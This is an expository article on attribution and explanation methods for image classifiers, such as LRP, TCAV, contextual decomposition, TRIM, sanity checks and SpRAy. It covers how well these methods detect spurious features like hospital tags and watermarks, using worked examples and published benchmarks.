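Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated, so the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. When the calculation runs backwards through these units, guided backpropagation discards negative values to emphasise evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest maps for some images but often failed on those with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at separating the evidence for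 two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog.

Many heatmaps show only the absolute values of the scores. This gave Smilkov and colleagues clearer pictures on ImageNet, but it hides whether a region counted for or against the class. Such a heatmap could highlight a coloured patch next to a mole without showing that the patch pushed the prediction towards benign.

Delzer and Bender make their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and keep the sign of each pixel's score. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output. In one portrait of a person who was not smiling, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and a bold watermark counted against it.

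The engineer also has to choose which class's score to explain. According to Adebayo and colleagues, attributions can confirm that a model relies on a visible spurious feature only if they are computed for the class associated with that feature. For a tagged knee image, the engineer would need to explain the arthritis score.

### Concepts, training examples and counterfactual images

Concept activation methods measure how a network responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, rather than scoring pixels. In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the engineer runs images with and without the tag through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Up to this point the method is a probe, which shows only whether the layer encodes the tag.

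The next step tests whether the rest of the network responds to it. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v. Delzer and Bender give the sensitivity of the class score to the concept as

S = ∇ₐh(a) · v

where a stands for the layer's activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into a class score. In a layer with only two activations, v might be (1, 0). If the gradient of the arthritis score is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2. If the gradient is (0, 3), the sensitivity is 0, because the layer encodes the tag but the score doesn't respond to small changes in that direction. TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

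The vector's accuracy depends on the examples used to train the classifier. If most of the tagged images show arthritis and most of the untagged ones do not, the classifier learns a mixture of tag and disease. Delzer and Bender therefore usually take all the examples from a single class. They also cite evidence that noise can tilt the vector away from the concept. Because the engineer has to supply the examples, TCAV can only test a feature that she has already thought of.

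Influence ranking returns the training images that most affect the network's error on a given test image. Koh and Liang's 2017 method estimates how that error would change if a training image had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the network each time. If the most influential images for a tagged knee all have the same tag, the engineer may suspect the tag. But the images may also share a diagnosis, a hospital and a scanner, and the ranking doesn't show which shared feature mattered. Adebayo and colleagues add that the test image itself has to contain the suspected feature.

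A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered to change the model's decision, and the alteration shows what evidence the model uses. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a network that sorts portraits into smiling and not smiling. In its training data, smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. When the network classified a face as not smiling, changing the mouth into a smile reversed the decision, and so did making the watermark bolder while leaving the mouth alone.

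Delzer and Bender call the first image a true counterfactual, because it alters the causal feature, and the second a false one. A false counterfactual can explain the model's decision accurately, since it reveals that the watermark affects that decision. It is called false because the person is still not smiling. Someone who knows what a smile looks like has to make that judgement, and for a radiograph that person has to be a radiologist.

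Counterfactual methods look for a small change that flips the decision, and they try to keep the changed image realistic. Barely visible noise can often flip the decision too, but the resulting image, known as an adversarial example, gives no information about the concepts the network relies on. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, the method Delzer and Bender use, makes its changes through a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images. It is also designed to try a different feature on each new attempt and to change only one at a time, because if the mouth and the watermark changed together, nobody could tell which had flipped the decision.

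### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a group of features that the user picks, such as all the pixels of the tag. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced it for LSTMs, networks that read text word by word. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to image networks.

CD follows the network's calculation forwards and splits the output of every layer into two parts. β (beta) is the part due to the chosen features, and γ (gamma) is the rest. At each layer they add up to the actual output, so at the end

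β(x) + γ(x) = g(x)

where g(x) stands for the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The final β is the score of the chosen features. Computing it takes about as much work as an ordinary prediction.

Each type of layer needs its own rule for the split. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b, called the bias. The weights apply to β and γ separately, but the bias belongs to neither, so CD shares it out according to the absolute size of the two weighted parts:

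β_i = Wβ_{i−1} + b × |Wβ_{i−1}| / (|Wβ_{i−1}| + |Wγ_{i−1}|)

γ_i = Wγ_{i−1} + b × |Wγ_{i−1}| / (|Wβ_{i−1}| + |Wγ_{i−1}|)

At a ReLU, β goes through as if it were alone, and γ receives whatever is left of the real output:

β_i = ReLU(β_{i−1})

γ_i = ReLU(β_{i−1} + γ_{i−1}) − ReLU(β_{i−1})

Image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small area. CD keeps the β and γ values at the positions of those activations.

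For example, a ReLU unit might have a bias of 1 and two inputs, a tag and a lesion, each with a value of 1. The chosen feature is the tag. If the tag's weight is 3 and the lesion's is 1, their weighted inputs are 3 and 1, so the tag receives three quarters of the bias. This makes β 3.75 and γ 1.25. The ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive, and they add up to the unit's output of 5.

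Now suppose the lesion's weight is −4. The weighted parts are 3 and −4, and the tag receives three sevenths of the bias, so β is about 3.43 and γ about −3.43. They cancel, and the unit outputs 0. The ReLU rule still passes on a β of 3.43, because it applies the ReLU to β alone, and it sets γ to −3.43 so that the two sum to 0. But removing the tag would not change the output, because the lesion and the bias alone give −3, which the ReLU also turns into 0.

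The opposite error is also possible. If the weights are −3 for the tag and 4 for the lesion, the unit outputs 2 with the tag and 5 without it. β is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to 0, so the tag gets a score of 0 even though it lowers the output by 3.

| Weights (tag, lesion) | Unit's output | Change in output due to the tag | CD score of the tag (β) | Integrated gradients, baseline of zero |
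|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | +3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 3, −4 | 0 | 0 | 3.43 | 3 |
| −3, 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

A large score therefore need not mean a large effect on the output. The table shows that this is true of integrated gradients as well as CD. Integrated gradients also give the tag a score of 3 in the second case, because the unit stays active along the whole path from the baseline to the real image. In a full network, later layers combine many such units, and some of the errors may cancel. An engineer cannot assume that they do, so a high β for the tag is a reason to remove the tag and run the network again. The third case is relevant to features such as coloured patches, which lower the score for cancer.

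The second result follows from CD's purpose, which Murdoch and colleagues described as finding phrases whose meaning the rest of a sentence overturns. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other methods they compared rated "favorite" as negative or neutral. This detail is useful to someone reading reviews, but for someone checking reliance it means that β can include evidence that the rest of the image cancels out.

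The score also depends on the rules CD uses. For nonlinear steps, the original CD averaged β's effect over the orders in which the parts could enter. With two parts, this is the average of β's effect when it enters first and when it enters second. For the ReLU in the second case, this gives (3.43 + 0) / 2, or about 1.71, half the score under the newer rule. Singh, Murdoch and Yu changed the bias and ReLU rules because an earlier version performed poorly on deep image networks. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes CD as an approximation that cannot exactly compute a word's effect on the prediction, partly because it must allocate credit for interactions between words.

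Features can interact, which is a good reason to score them in groups. Singh, Murdoch and Yu's search starts with small patches and adds neighbouring ones, ranking each addition by how much it changes the group's CD score. They applied it to a network that had classified a photograph as "puck" and found that the network was using the hockey player's skates as well as the puck. "Puck" stood out from the other leading classes only when the two patches merged. Skates are reasonable evidence for a puck in ImageNet but might not be elsewhere. Because CD runs forwards through the network, it also takes little enough computation to use during training. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used CD scores to penalise a network for relying on unwanted features.

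### Scoring frequencies instead of pixels

A tag occupies a small group of pixels that the user can select, but scanner noise, blur, colour casts and compression can affect the entire image. The traces of the hospital system in the pneumonia study were similarly widespread. Scores for individual pixels can make a feature this widespread look unimportant.

Suppose that scanner noise adds 5 points to a class score, spread evenly over a 256-by-256-pixel radiograph, and that a 400-pixel tag adds 2 points. Each pixel then receives about 0.00008 points for the noise, and each pixel of the tag receives another 0.005 for the tag. On the heatmap, the tag is more than 60 times as bright as its surroundings, although the noise adds more than twice as much to the score.

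Transformation importance (TRIM), from Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, scores features in a different representation of the image. The Fourier transform, for instance, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. If T is the transformation and T⁻¹ its inverse, which turns the waves back into pixels, TRIM rewrites the model f as

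f′ = f ∘ T⁻¹

The new function f′ takes frequencies as its input, converts them into an image and runs the original network on it. Its predictions are the same, and nobody has to retrain anything. The user then picks the frequencies to score with a mask M, which is 1 for those frequencies and 0 for all others. The definition is

TRIM(s) = attr(f′; s), where s = M ⊙ T(x)

Here attr is any attribution method, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. When attr is CD, β starts as the image with only the chosen frequencies, and γ starts as the rest of the image. The rules for each layer stay the same. In the example above, if the noise lies within a single frequency band, an accurate attribution method would assign the noise's 5 points to that band as a single score.

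Some transformations lose information, so T⁻¹ does not return exactly the original image, and the network could be run on an image unlike any in its training data. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) corrects for this by storing the difference r between the original and the reconstructed image and adding it back, so that f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s) + r).

TRIM requires the user to choose a transformation in which the suspected feature stands out. Frequencies work well for noise and blur but poorly for a tag, because its sharp edges spread over many frequencies. Frequencies also do not directly show where in the image the evidence was, and a high-frequency band may contain fine lung texture as well as scanner noise. The transformation can instead group words into topics, as Singh, Ha and colleagues did when they applied TRIM to a classifier of fake news.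 The topic that contributed most to the label "fake" included the words "clinton" and "emails". A network that relied on that topic could misjudge accurate articles about it.

### Location is not meaning

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the evidence was. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of recognising cars, where the body of the car is a causal cue and a highway behind it is a spurious one. A heatmap can separate these cues because they occupy different pixels, but it cannot separate the car's shape from its colour. If most cars in the training data were red, a network that relied on redness and one that relied on shape could both produce a heatmap that highlights the car.

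Chest drains pose the same difficulty in medicine, because a drain can lie in the same part of the chest as the air it removes. The region highlighted in a heatmap may then contain both the disease and the spurious feature, and a radiologist might reasonably conclude that the network had found the pneumothorax. Using CD to score the drain's pixels as a group would help only partly, because those pixels also show the lung or air behind the drain.

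Delzer and Bender note that overlapping features are especially hard to assess when several cover the whole image, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Conditional relevance propagation, a variant of LRP, addresses this by passing scores only through selected channels, which are sets of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image, and producing a separate heatmap for each selection. This works best when a channel corresponds to one recognisable concept, which a person still has to identify.

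Some evidence is the absence of a feature, which leaves a heatmap nothing to highlight. In the skin cancer data, only benign images had coloured patches, so a network trained on those data could treat the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. In a photograph without a patch, the heatmap's scores may then fall on the mole, where a dermatologist would expect them.

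## How is a test built so that the right answer is known?

Nobody knows in advance what the network learned, so a heatmap that highlights the mole cannot show whether the network responded to the mole or to a missing patch. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on a family of heatmap methods called class activation maps, describes the correct explanation of a real image as "fundamentally ill-defined."

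Many evaluations assume, without checking, which features the model uses. In the "pointing game", a person outlines the object in the image, and a heatmap scores well if it falls inside the outline. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, object that a network may recognise a baseball bat by the player and the glove. A faithful heatmap would then highlight them and score badly. The pointing game is therefore least reliable for models that use spurious features, the ones an engineer most wants to find.

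In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) judge explanations by the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship. An engineer checking whether a model relies on a hospital tag needs the same standard, so the engineer has to establish what the model uses before judging the explanation.

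### Planting a feature and measuring reliance

Adebayo and colleagues first chose three features to plant: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The blur is harder to see than the tag or the stripes. Each feature affects a known part of the image, so the researchers knew which pixels a faithful heatmap should highlight if a model relied on it.

The researchers next planted a feature in one class. In one task, a network estimates bone age by sorting children's hand radiographs into five stages, from infancy to post-puberty. The researchers pasted the tag onto the pre-puberty training images only. They used the same procedure on knee radiographs graded for arthritis and on photographs of ten dog breeds. Then they trained networks in the ordinary way, without instructing them to use the tag. The tag predicts its class perfectly in these data,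 so a network can readily learn to use it.

Before looking at any explanation, they confirmed that the network had in fact learned it. Their measure is the spurious score, where f(x) is the class the model predicts for image x and j is the class tied to the planted feature:

SC = P( f(x with the feature) = j, given that x lacks the feature and f(x) ≠ j )

This measure is the share of images not already assigned to class j that move to class j when someone adds the feature. We can illustrate it with three invented models and 200 hand radiographs that have no tag.

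| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without the tag | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Already classified as pre-puberty | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Images left to test | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Move to pre-puberty when the tag is added | 144 | 8 | 80 |
| Spurious score | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The score excludes the 40 images because the model would classify them as pre-puberty with or without the tag. If it included them, Model B would score 48 out of 200, or 0.24, although the tag changed only eight of its predictions.

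Adebayo and colleagues call a model reliant (in their words, a "spurious model") if its score is above 0.85 for any of the planted features. They call it normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three features, a total of fifteen scores in the bone age task. Model A is reliant. Model B would be normal if its other fourteen scores were as low. Model C is neither. A test would leave it out because the tag influences half of its predictions, so it is unclear how strongly a faithful heatmap should highlight the tag.

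The normal models also control for the effect of editing the image. Pasting anything onto a radiograph might affect a network's output, as DeGrave and colleagues recognised when they swapped random patches between COVID-19 images. If the same tag hardly affects a normal model, the pasting alone is unlikely to explain why 90% of the images change class in a model that relies on the tag.

A model can count as "normal" even if the tag affects its predictions. In the bone age task, the tag could move an image's prediction to any of four other stages. If just under 10% of the eligible images moved to each stage, the tag would change almost 40% of the predictions and the model would still count as normal. The score also excludes changes in probability that are too small to change the predicted class. A heatmap that faintly highlights the tag in a normal model could therefore be accurate, even if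 a study counts it as a false alarm.

The researchers examined explanations only after sorting the models. For a reliant model and a tagged image, the right answer is a heatmap that highlights only the tag. For images without a tag, the researchers compared explanations from reliant and normal models to see whether a user who never comes across the tag would notice anything wrong. For tagged images, they made the same comparison to measure false alarms.

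### Why planting alone is not enough

A researcher who plants a tag but skips the behavioural check cannot interpret a heatmap that does not highlight the tag. The method might have missed the tag, or the network might not have used it because the bones were easier to learn from.

A network may also rely only slightly on a planted feature. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a different share of the training images for each network. When the share was 25%, the watermark changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6%. At higher shares the change reached 50%, and the network called every watermarked image a zebra and every clean one a horse, so it classified half of the clean test images correctly.

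The same experiment ranked twelve image segments by attribution. Between those two points, the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, where 1 is the top. The researchers count this as a success, because the attributions pointed to the watermark before accuracy had changed much. But the rank was a poor measure of how much the network relied on the watermark, since it was close to the top both when the watermark had little effect and when it fully determined the predictions.

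*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses handwritten models instead of trained ones because knowing the data does not reveal which features a particular trained model uses. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The researchers pair each handwritten model with synthetic data, so that the right answer is known by construction. However, a handwritten model may not resemble any trained model, and an attribution method could do well on one and badly on the other.

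*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a protocol for text models by Bastings and colleagues. They insert known shortcut words into the training texts, verify that the trained model uses them, and only then check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top.

A test can also treat reliance as a matter of degree instead of using cut-offs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces a method that scores named concepts and tests it by planting a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rises, the classifier relies more on the shortcut and less on the real concepts, and a gap in accuracy measures this shift. If the attributions are faithful, the scores of the real concepts should shrink as the gap grows. They did, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. However, the method's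 own designers ran the test, and these averages over many images do not show whether the explanation of any single image is right.

### Simulations in which the researcher writes the rule

When a feature is planted in real images, the network may still use other evidence, such as bones, fur or backgrounds. A simulation removes that uncertainty because the researcher generates all the data. In the frequency simulation described earlier, where a single frequency sets the label, Singh and colleagues filled each input with independent random numbers and trained a three-layer network on these inputs. The table shows how often each of four attribution methods, applied through TRIM, failed to rank that frequency first.

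| Attribution method | Error | Datasets with an error, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.4% | 2 |
| DeepLift | 3.6% | 18 |
| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the difference back to the inputs. SHAP estimates a feature's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other features. CD leads both by much more than the reported margins of error, which are 0.3 points for CD and 0.8 to 0.9 points for the others. The differences among the other three are too small to rank them.

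Only the chosen frequency predicted the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must have been using it, and the researchers did not need to check this separately. This also made the task much easier than one with radiographs, where a hospital tag is correlated with disease, scanner and ward. The simulated frequencies were independent of each other. Because the label depended on one frequency alone, the simulation did not test how a method divides credit between features that work together or against each other. Every network relied on some frequency and every method had to rank one first, so the simulation could not include a model for which the right answer was to flag nothing. The chosen frequency was also the true rule, so the network was always using the feature it should have used.

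Kim and colleagues built harder rules. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations. The letter represents the true feature and the boxes represent spurious ones. By labelling the combinations according to a rule, the researchers trained networks to follow seven different rules, including these four:

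| Type of rule | Label 1 if | Label 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, true feature only | The letter is B | The letter is A |
| Simple, spurious feature only | The large box is present | It is absent |
| Complex, spurious features only | Both boxes are present | Either box is absent |
| Complex, conditional | Both boxes are present, or there is no small box and the letter is B | Only the small box is present, or there is no small box and the letter is A |

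They then tested each network on new images of every combination. Some combinations differ in only one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all combinations shows which objects the network's predictions depend on.

Kim and colleagues counted a heatmap as a success if more than half of its total attribution fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, all ten methods passed on average except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, an older relative of guided backpropagation. Only one variant of DeepLift succeeded on every combination under both simple rules. Under the same rule, results got worse as more objects appeared in the image, because some of the attribution moved to objects that the network ignored.

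For four of the five complex rules, no method succeeded on every combination. For the fifth, which required both boxes, only a variant of LRP did. Heatmaps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them. This is a serious failure for someone looking for spurious features, because a network that uses the letter would look the same as one that uses the boxes.

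The black background probably made some methods look better than they are. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies by pixel values, so every black pixel scores zero and all the attribution lands on the white objects, regardless of what the network does. The four methods that failed the simple rules do not multiply by pixel values, so they lack this advantage. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below the halfway mark, even under the simple rules. They conclude that the benchmark gives a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice.

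Even here, the right answer involves some judgement. Under the conditional rule, a network uses the letter only when the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues count the letter as the relevant object in such an image, but the box's absence also influenced the prediction, and a heatmap can't highlight a box that isn't there. They did not test CD, so its success in the frequency simulation doesn't show how well it would work on these rules.

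### Benchmarks from 2026

Several newer benchmarks try to reach realistic data without giving up the known answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that Hesse and colleagues put together from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The importance of part j is the drop in the model's output when the researchers remove that part:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

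If a class score is 0.9 with the beak and 0.3 without it, the beak's importance is 0.6. Covering the beak in an ordinary photograph would produce an image unlike any the network has seen, and that unfamiliarity alone might change the output. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data.

The 2026 benchmark extends the method to black-and-white silhouettes, time series that trace a bird's outline, and tables of numbers. Tests with it revealed significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. The time-series model was mediocre, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false positives) of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low score does not matter, because removing a part measures what the model does whether its answers are right or wrong. This is an advantage over the frequency simulation,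 which only works if the network has learned the rule almost perfectly.

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, though. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its wings, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. A method that highlighted both would then lose marks for a reasonable answer. For tables, the benchmark lowers each number by one step out of a hundred, which is close to a gradient. That favours methods that measure sensitivity over methods that divide up the whole score, so a method may do poorly because it measures something different.

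Other benchmarks derive the right answer from the data and assume that the model relies on the same evidence. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background carries no information about the shape, so the researchers count any attribution to the background as an error and reasonably assume that the network's evidence lies on the shape. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features, most of which are noise, and computes the correct attributions from the formula that generated the labels. It scores methods only on the test examples that the network classified correctly, roughly 840 to 920 out of 1,000 depending on the dataset. This makes it more likely that the network follows the formula on the scored examples, but a network can also predict the correct label without following it. *xaitimesynth*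 (2026) is a software package that generates such data for time series. It adds a pattern to a background signal and records the pattern's location, so research groups don't each have to write their own generator.

Planted features can also test methods that rank training examples. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the researchers put a small black-and-white grid in the corner of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a different grid for each class and relabelled the altered images as the next class in the list. When the network is given a new image with a grid, the training examples responsible for its prediction should be the altered ones from the same original class. One of the paper's methods, InfoLoss, found almost all of these examples, significantly more than existing methods did.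 It was no better than the strongest existing method at placing a correct example near the top of its ranking, so an engineer who checks only the first few images might not notice a difference.

This task is easier than finding a hospital tag because the altered labels are wrong, so only the grid can explain them. Knee images with a hospital tag may also share a diagnosis, which could explain their labels too.

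### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A researcher can also test an explanation without knowing the correct heatmap, if she knows the explanation should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which both apply to any trained network.

In the first test, the researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that depended on it should change. In the second, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled examples right. The network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a properly trained network, they don't explain the relationship between images and labels. In the researchers' example,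 diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, and an explanation that stays the same could not have been about the disease.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Mixed |
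| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but it still highlights plausible parts | Fail |

GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that preserves position in the image. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies this heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, also failed the test with random weights. SmoothGrad's heatmaps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

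The mixed result comes from multiplying by pixel values, which makes the image visible in the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned. The researchers compared heatmaps by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels. For integrated gradients, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the values kept their signs. It stayed high when the signs were removed, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. Since many heatmaps show only absolute values, a user could easily mistake the heatmap of a randomized network for that of a working one. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model, and its pictures closely resembled those of guided backpropagation.

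Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the verdict on guided backpropagation. One of the 2018 datasets was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on an empty background, so the correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network's output also depends mostly on the digit, so even a perfectly faithful method could highlight the same pixels for both networks. Photographs in ImageNet often show one centred object, so they could have a similar effect.

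In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the heatmap for image x, M_t is a model trained on task t, M′ is an untrained model, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 test is the special case with only natural tasks.

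They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. In all three, guided backpropagation produced different heatmaps for the trained and untrained networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the relevant one, as the plain gradient did.

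Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and judged the heatmaps largely by looking at examples, but their findings still show that the test's result depends on the data. They agree that a heatmap unrelated to the model is useless for debugging it. But they worry that the test may be too weak to separate one method from another once researchers choose the tasks carefully.

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, and coloured each pixel accordingly, would pass because its heatmaps would change completely with the weights or the labels, yet they would explain nothing. Failing is strong evidence against a method only where the correct heatmaps of the two networks should differ. The 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation also did not predict how well it would find a planted tag. In the later tests by Adebayo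 and colleagues, it matched the known answer most closely of the four attribution methods, but was also more prone to false alarms.

### Asking people to pick the better model

An explanation can pass every computed test and still not help the person reading it. Singh and colleagues addressed this by having eleven subjects compare a working network with a damaged copy, a comparison with a known right answer. They ran the study on three kinds of data.

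| Data | Weights shuffled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| MNIST digits | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

The subjects were graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. For each question, they saw explanations of both networks' predictions for two examples. Only the first network was right about one example, and only the second was right about the other, so the students could not choose a network by its correct answers. The explanations came from integrated gradients, CD, occlusion (which blanks out a group of features and records the drop in the score) or agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the search described earlier that merges neighbouring patches according to their CD scores. Each student made 36 comparisons.

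On film reviews, the students did better than guessing with ACD and with CD, and ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant. On digits, ACD did about as well as the other methods. On ImageNet, the students did better than guessing only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

These results are tentative because the numbers are small. Each method's result on each dataset is based on 33 answers about the same three sets of examples. Random guessing would give at least 22 correct answers about 4% of the time, so a method would need roughly two thirds correct to stand out from guessing. The students also ranked the four methods by how much each increased their trust in a prediction, and ACD ranked clearly highest on ImageNet and on film reviews. But there was no right answer to check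 those rankings against, and an explanation can increase trust even if it isn't faithful to the model.

For spurious features, the larger difficulty is that the students had to find a different kind of fault. Shuffling a network's weights damages it at random and makes it less accurate. A network that relies on a hospital tag has learned a consistent pattern, and on test data from the same hospitals it may be more accurate than a network that ignores the tag. A person who used explanations to pick the more accurate network could then choose the one that relies on the tag.

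## Can explanations reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects?

An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can add it to untagged radiographs and see whether the predictions change. If she suspects nothing, she has to notice the tag in an explanation. Two well-known cases seem to show that people can do this. In one, researchers discovered a copyright tag, which they had not planted, in photographs of horses. In the other, researchers deliberately used photographs of wolves with snow in the background to see whether other people would find the problem.

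### A tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, such as horses, cars and boats. One was a deep network pre-trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises small edge patterns in each part of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. They were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with horses above the rest, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

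Heatmaps made with LRP, the method that passes scores backwards through a model, highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network but the lower left corner of the photograph for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a copyright tag, as did about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

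The researchers say nobody had noticed these tags for almost a decade, so the heatmaps did reveal an unsuspected feature. But the circumstances were favourable, because the team had a second model with the same accuracy and a very different heatmap, which made the unusual one stand out. They were also looking for problems. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already used LRP to compare the same two kinds of model on this collection and to search for flaws in the data. The deep network, the kind of model now in common use, did not rely on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to what it had learned from the larger and more varied ImageNet.

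Reading heatmaps one at a time also depends on luck. If a fifth of the horse images have the tag, an engineer who looks at five at random has a one in three chance of seeing no tag (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only 1% have it, she has an 82% chance of missing it even if she looks at twenty.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces this sampling with a search through all the heatmaps for a class. It has four steps:

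1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links. There is one eigenvalue near zero for each well-separated group, so a jump in the sorted list suggests where to stop. If the smallest values were 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, there would probably be four groups.

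A person then looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier and the horse images. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, they highlighted hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. In the last two, they highlighted the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

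The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known feature. SpRAy also discovered a new one, in how the deep network recognised aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the team had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy put these images in a separate group, and when the researchers changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly. This is the best evidence that explanations can expose an unsuspected feature, because nobody had planted the feature, people had missed it, and an edit confirmed it.

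A person still has to recognise what the members of a SpRAy group have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which adapts the method to larger collections, notes that the original team determined the number of groups manually from the eigenvalues. The newer version projects the heatmaps into two dimensions for people to inspect.

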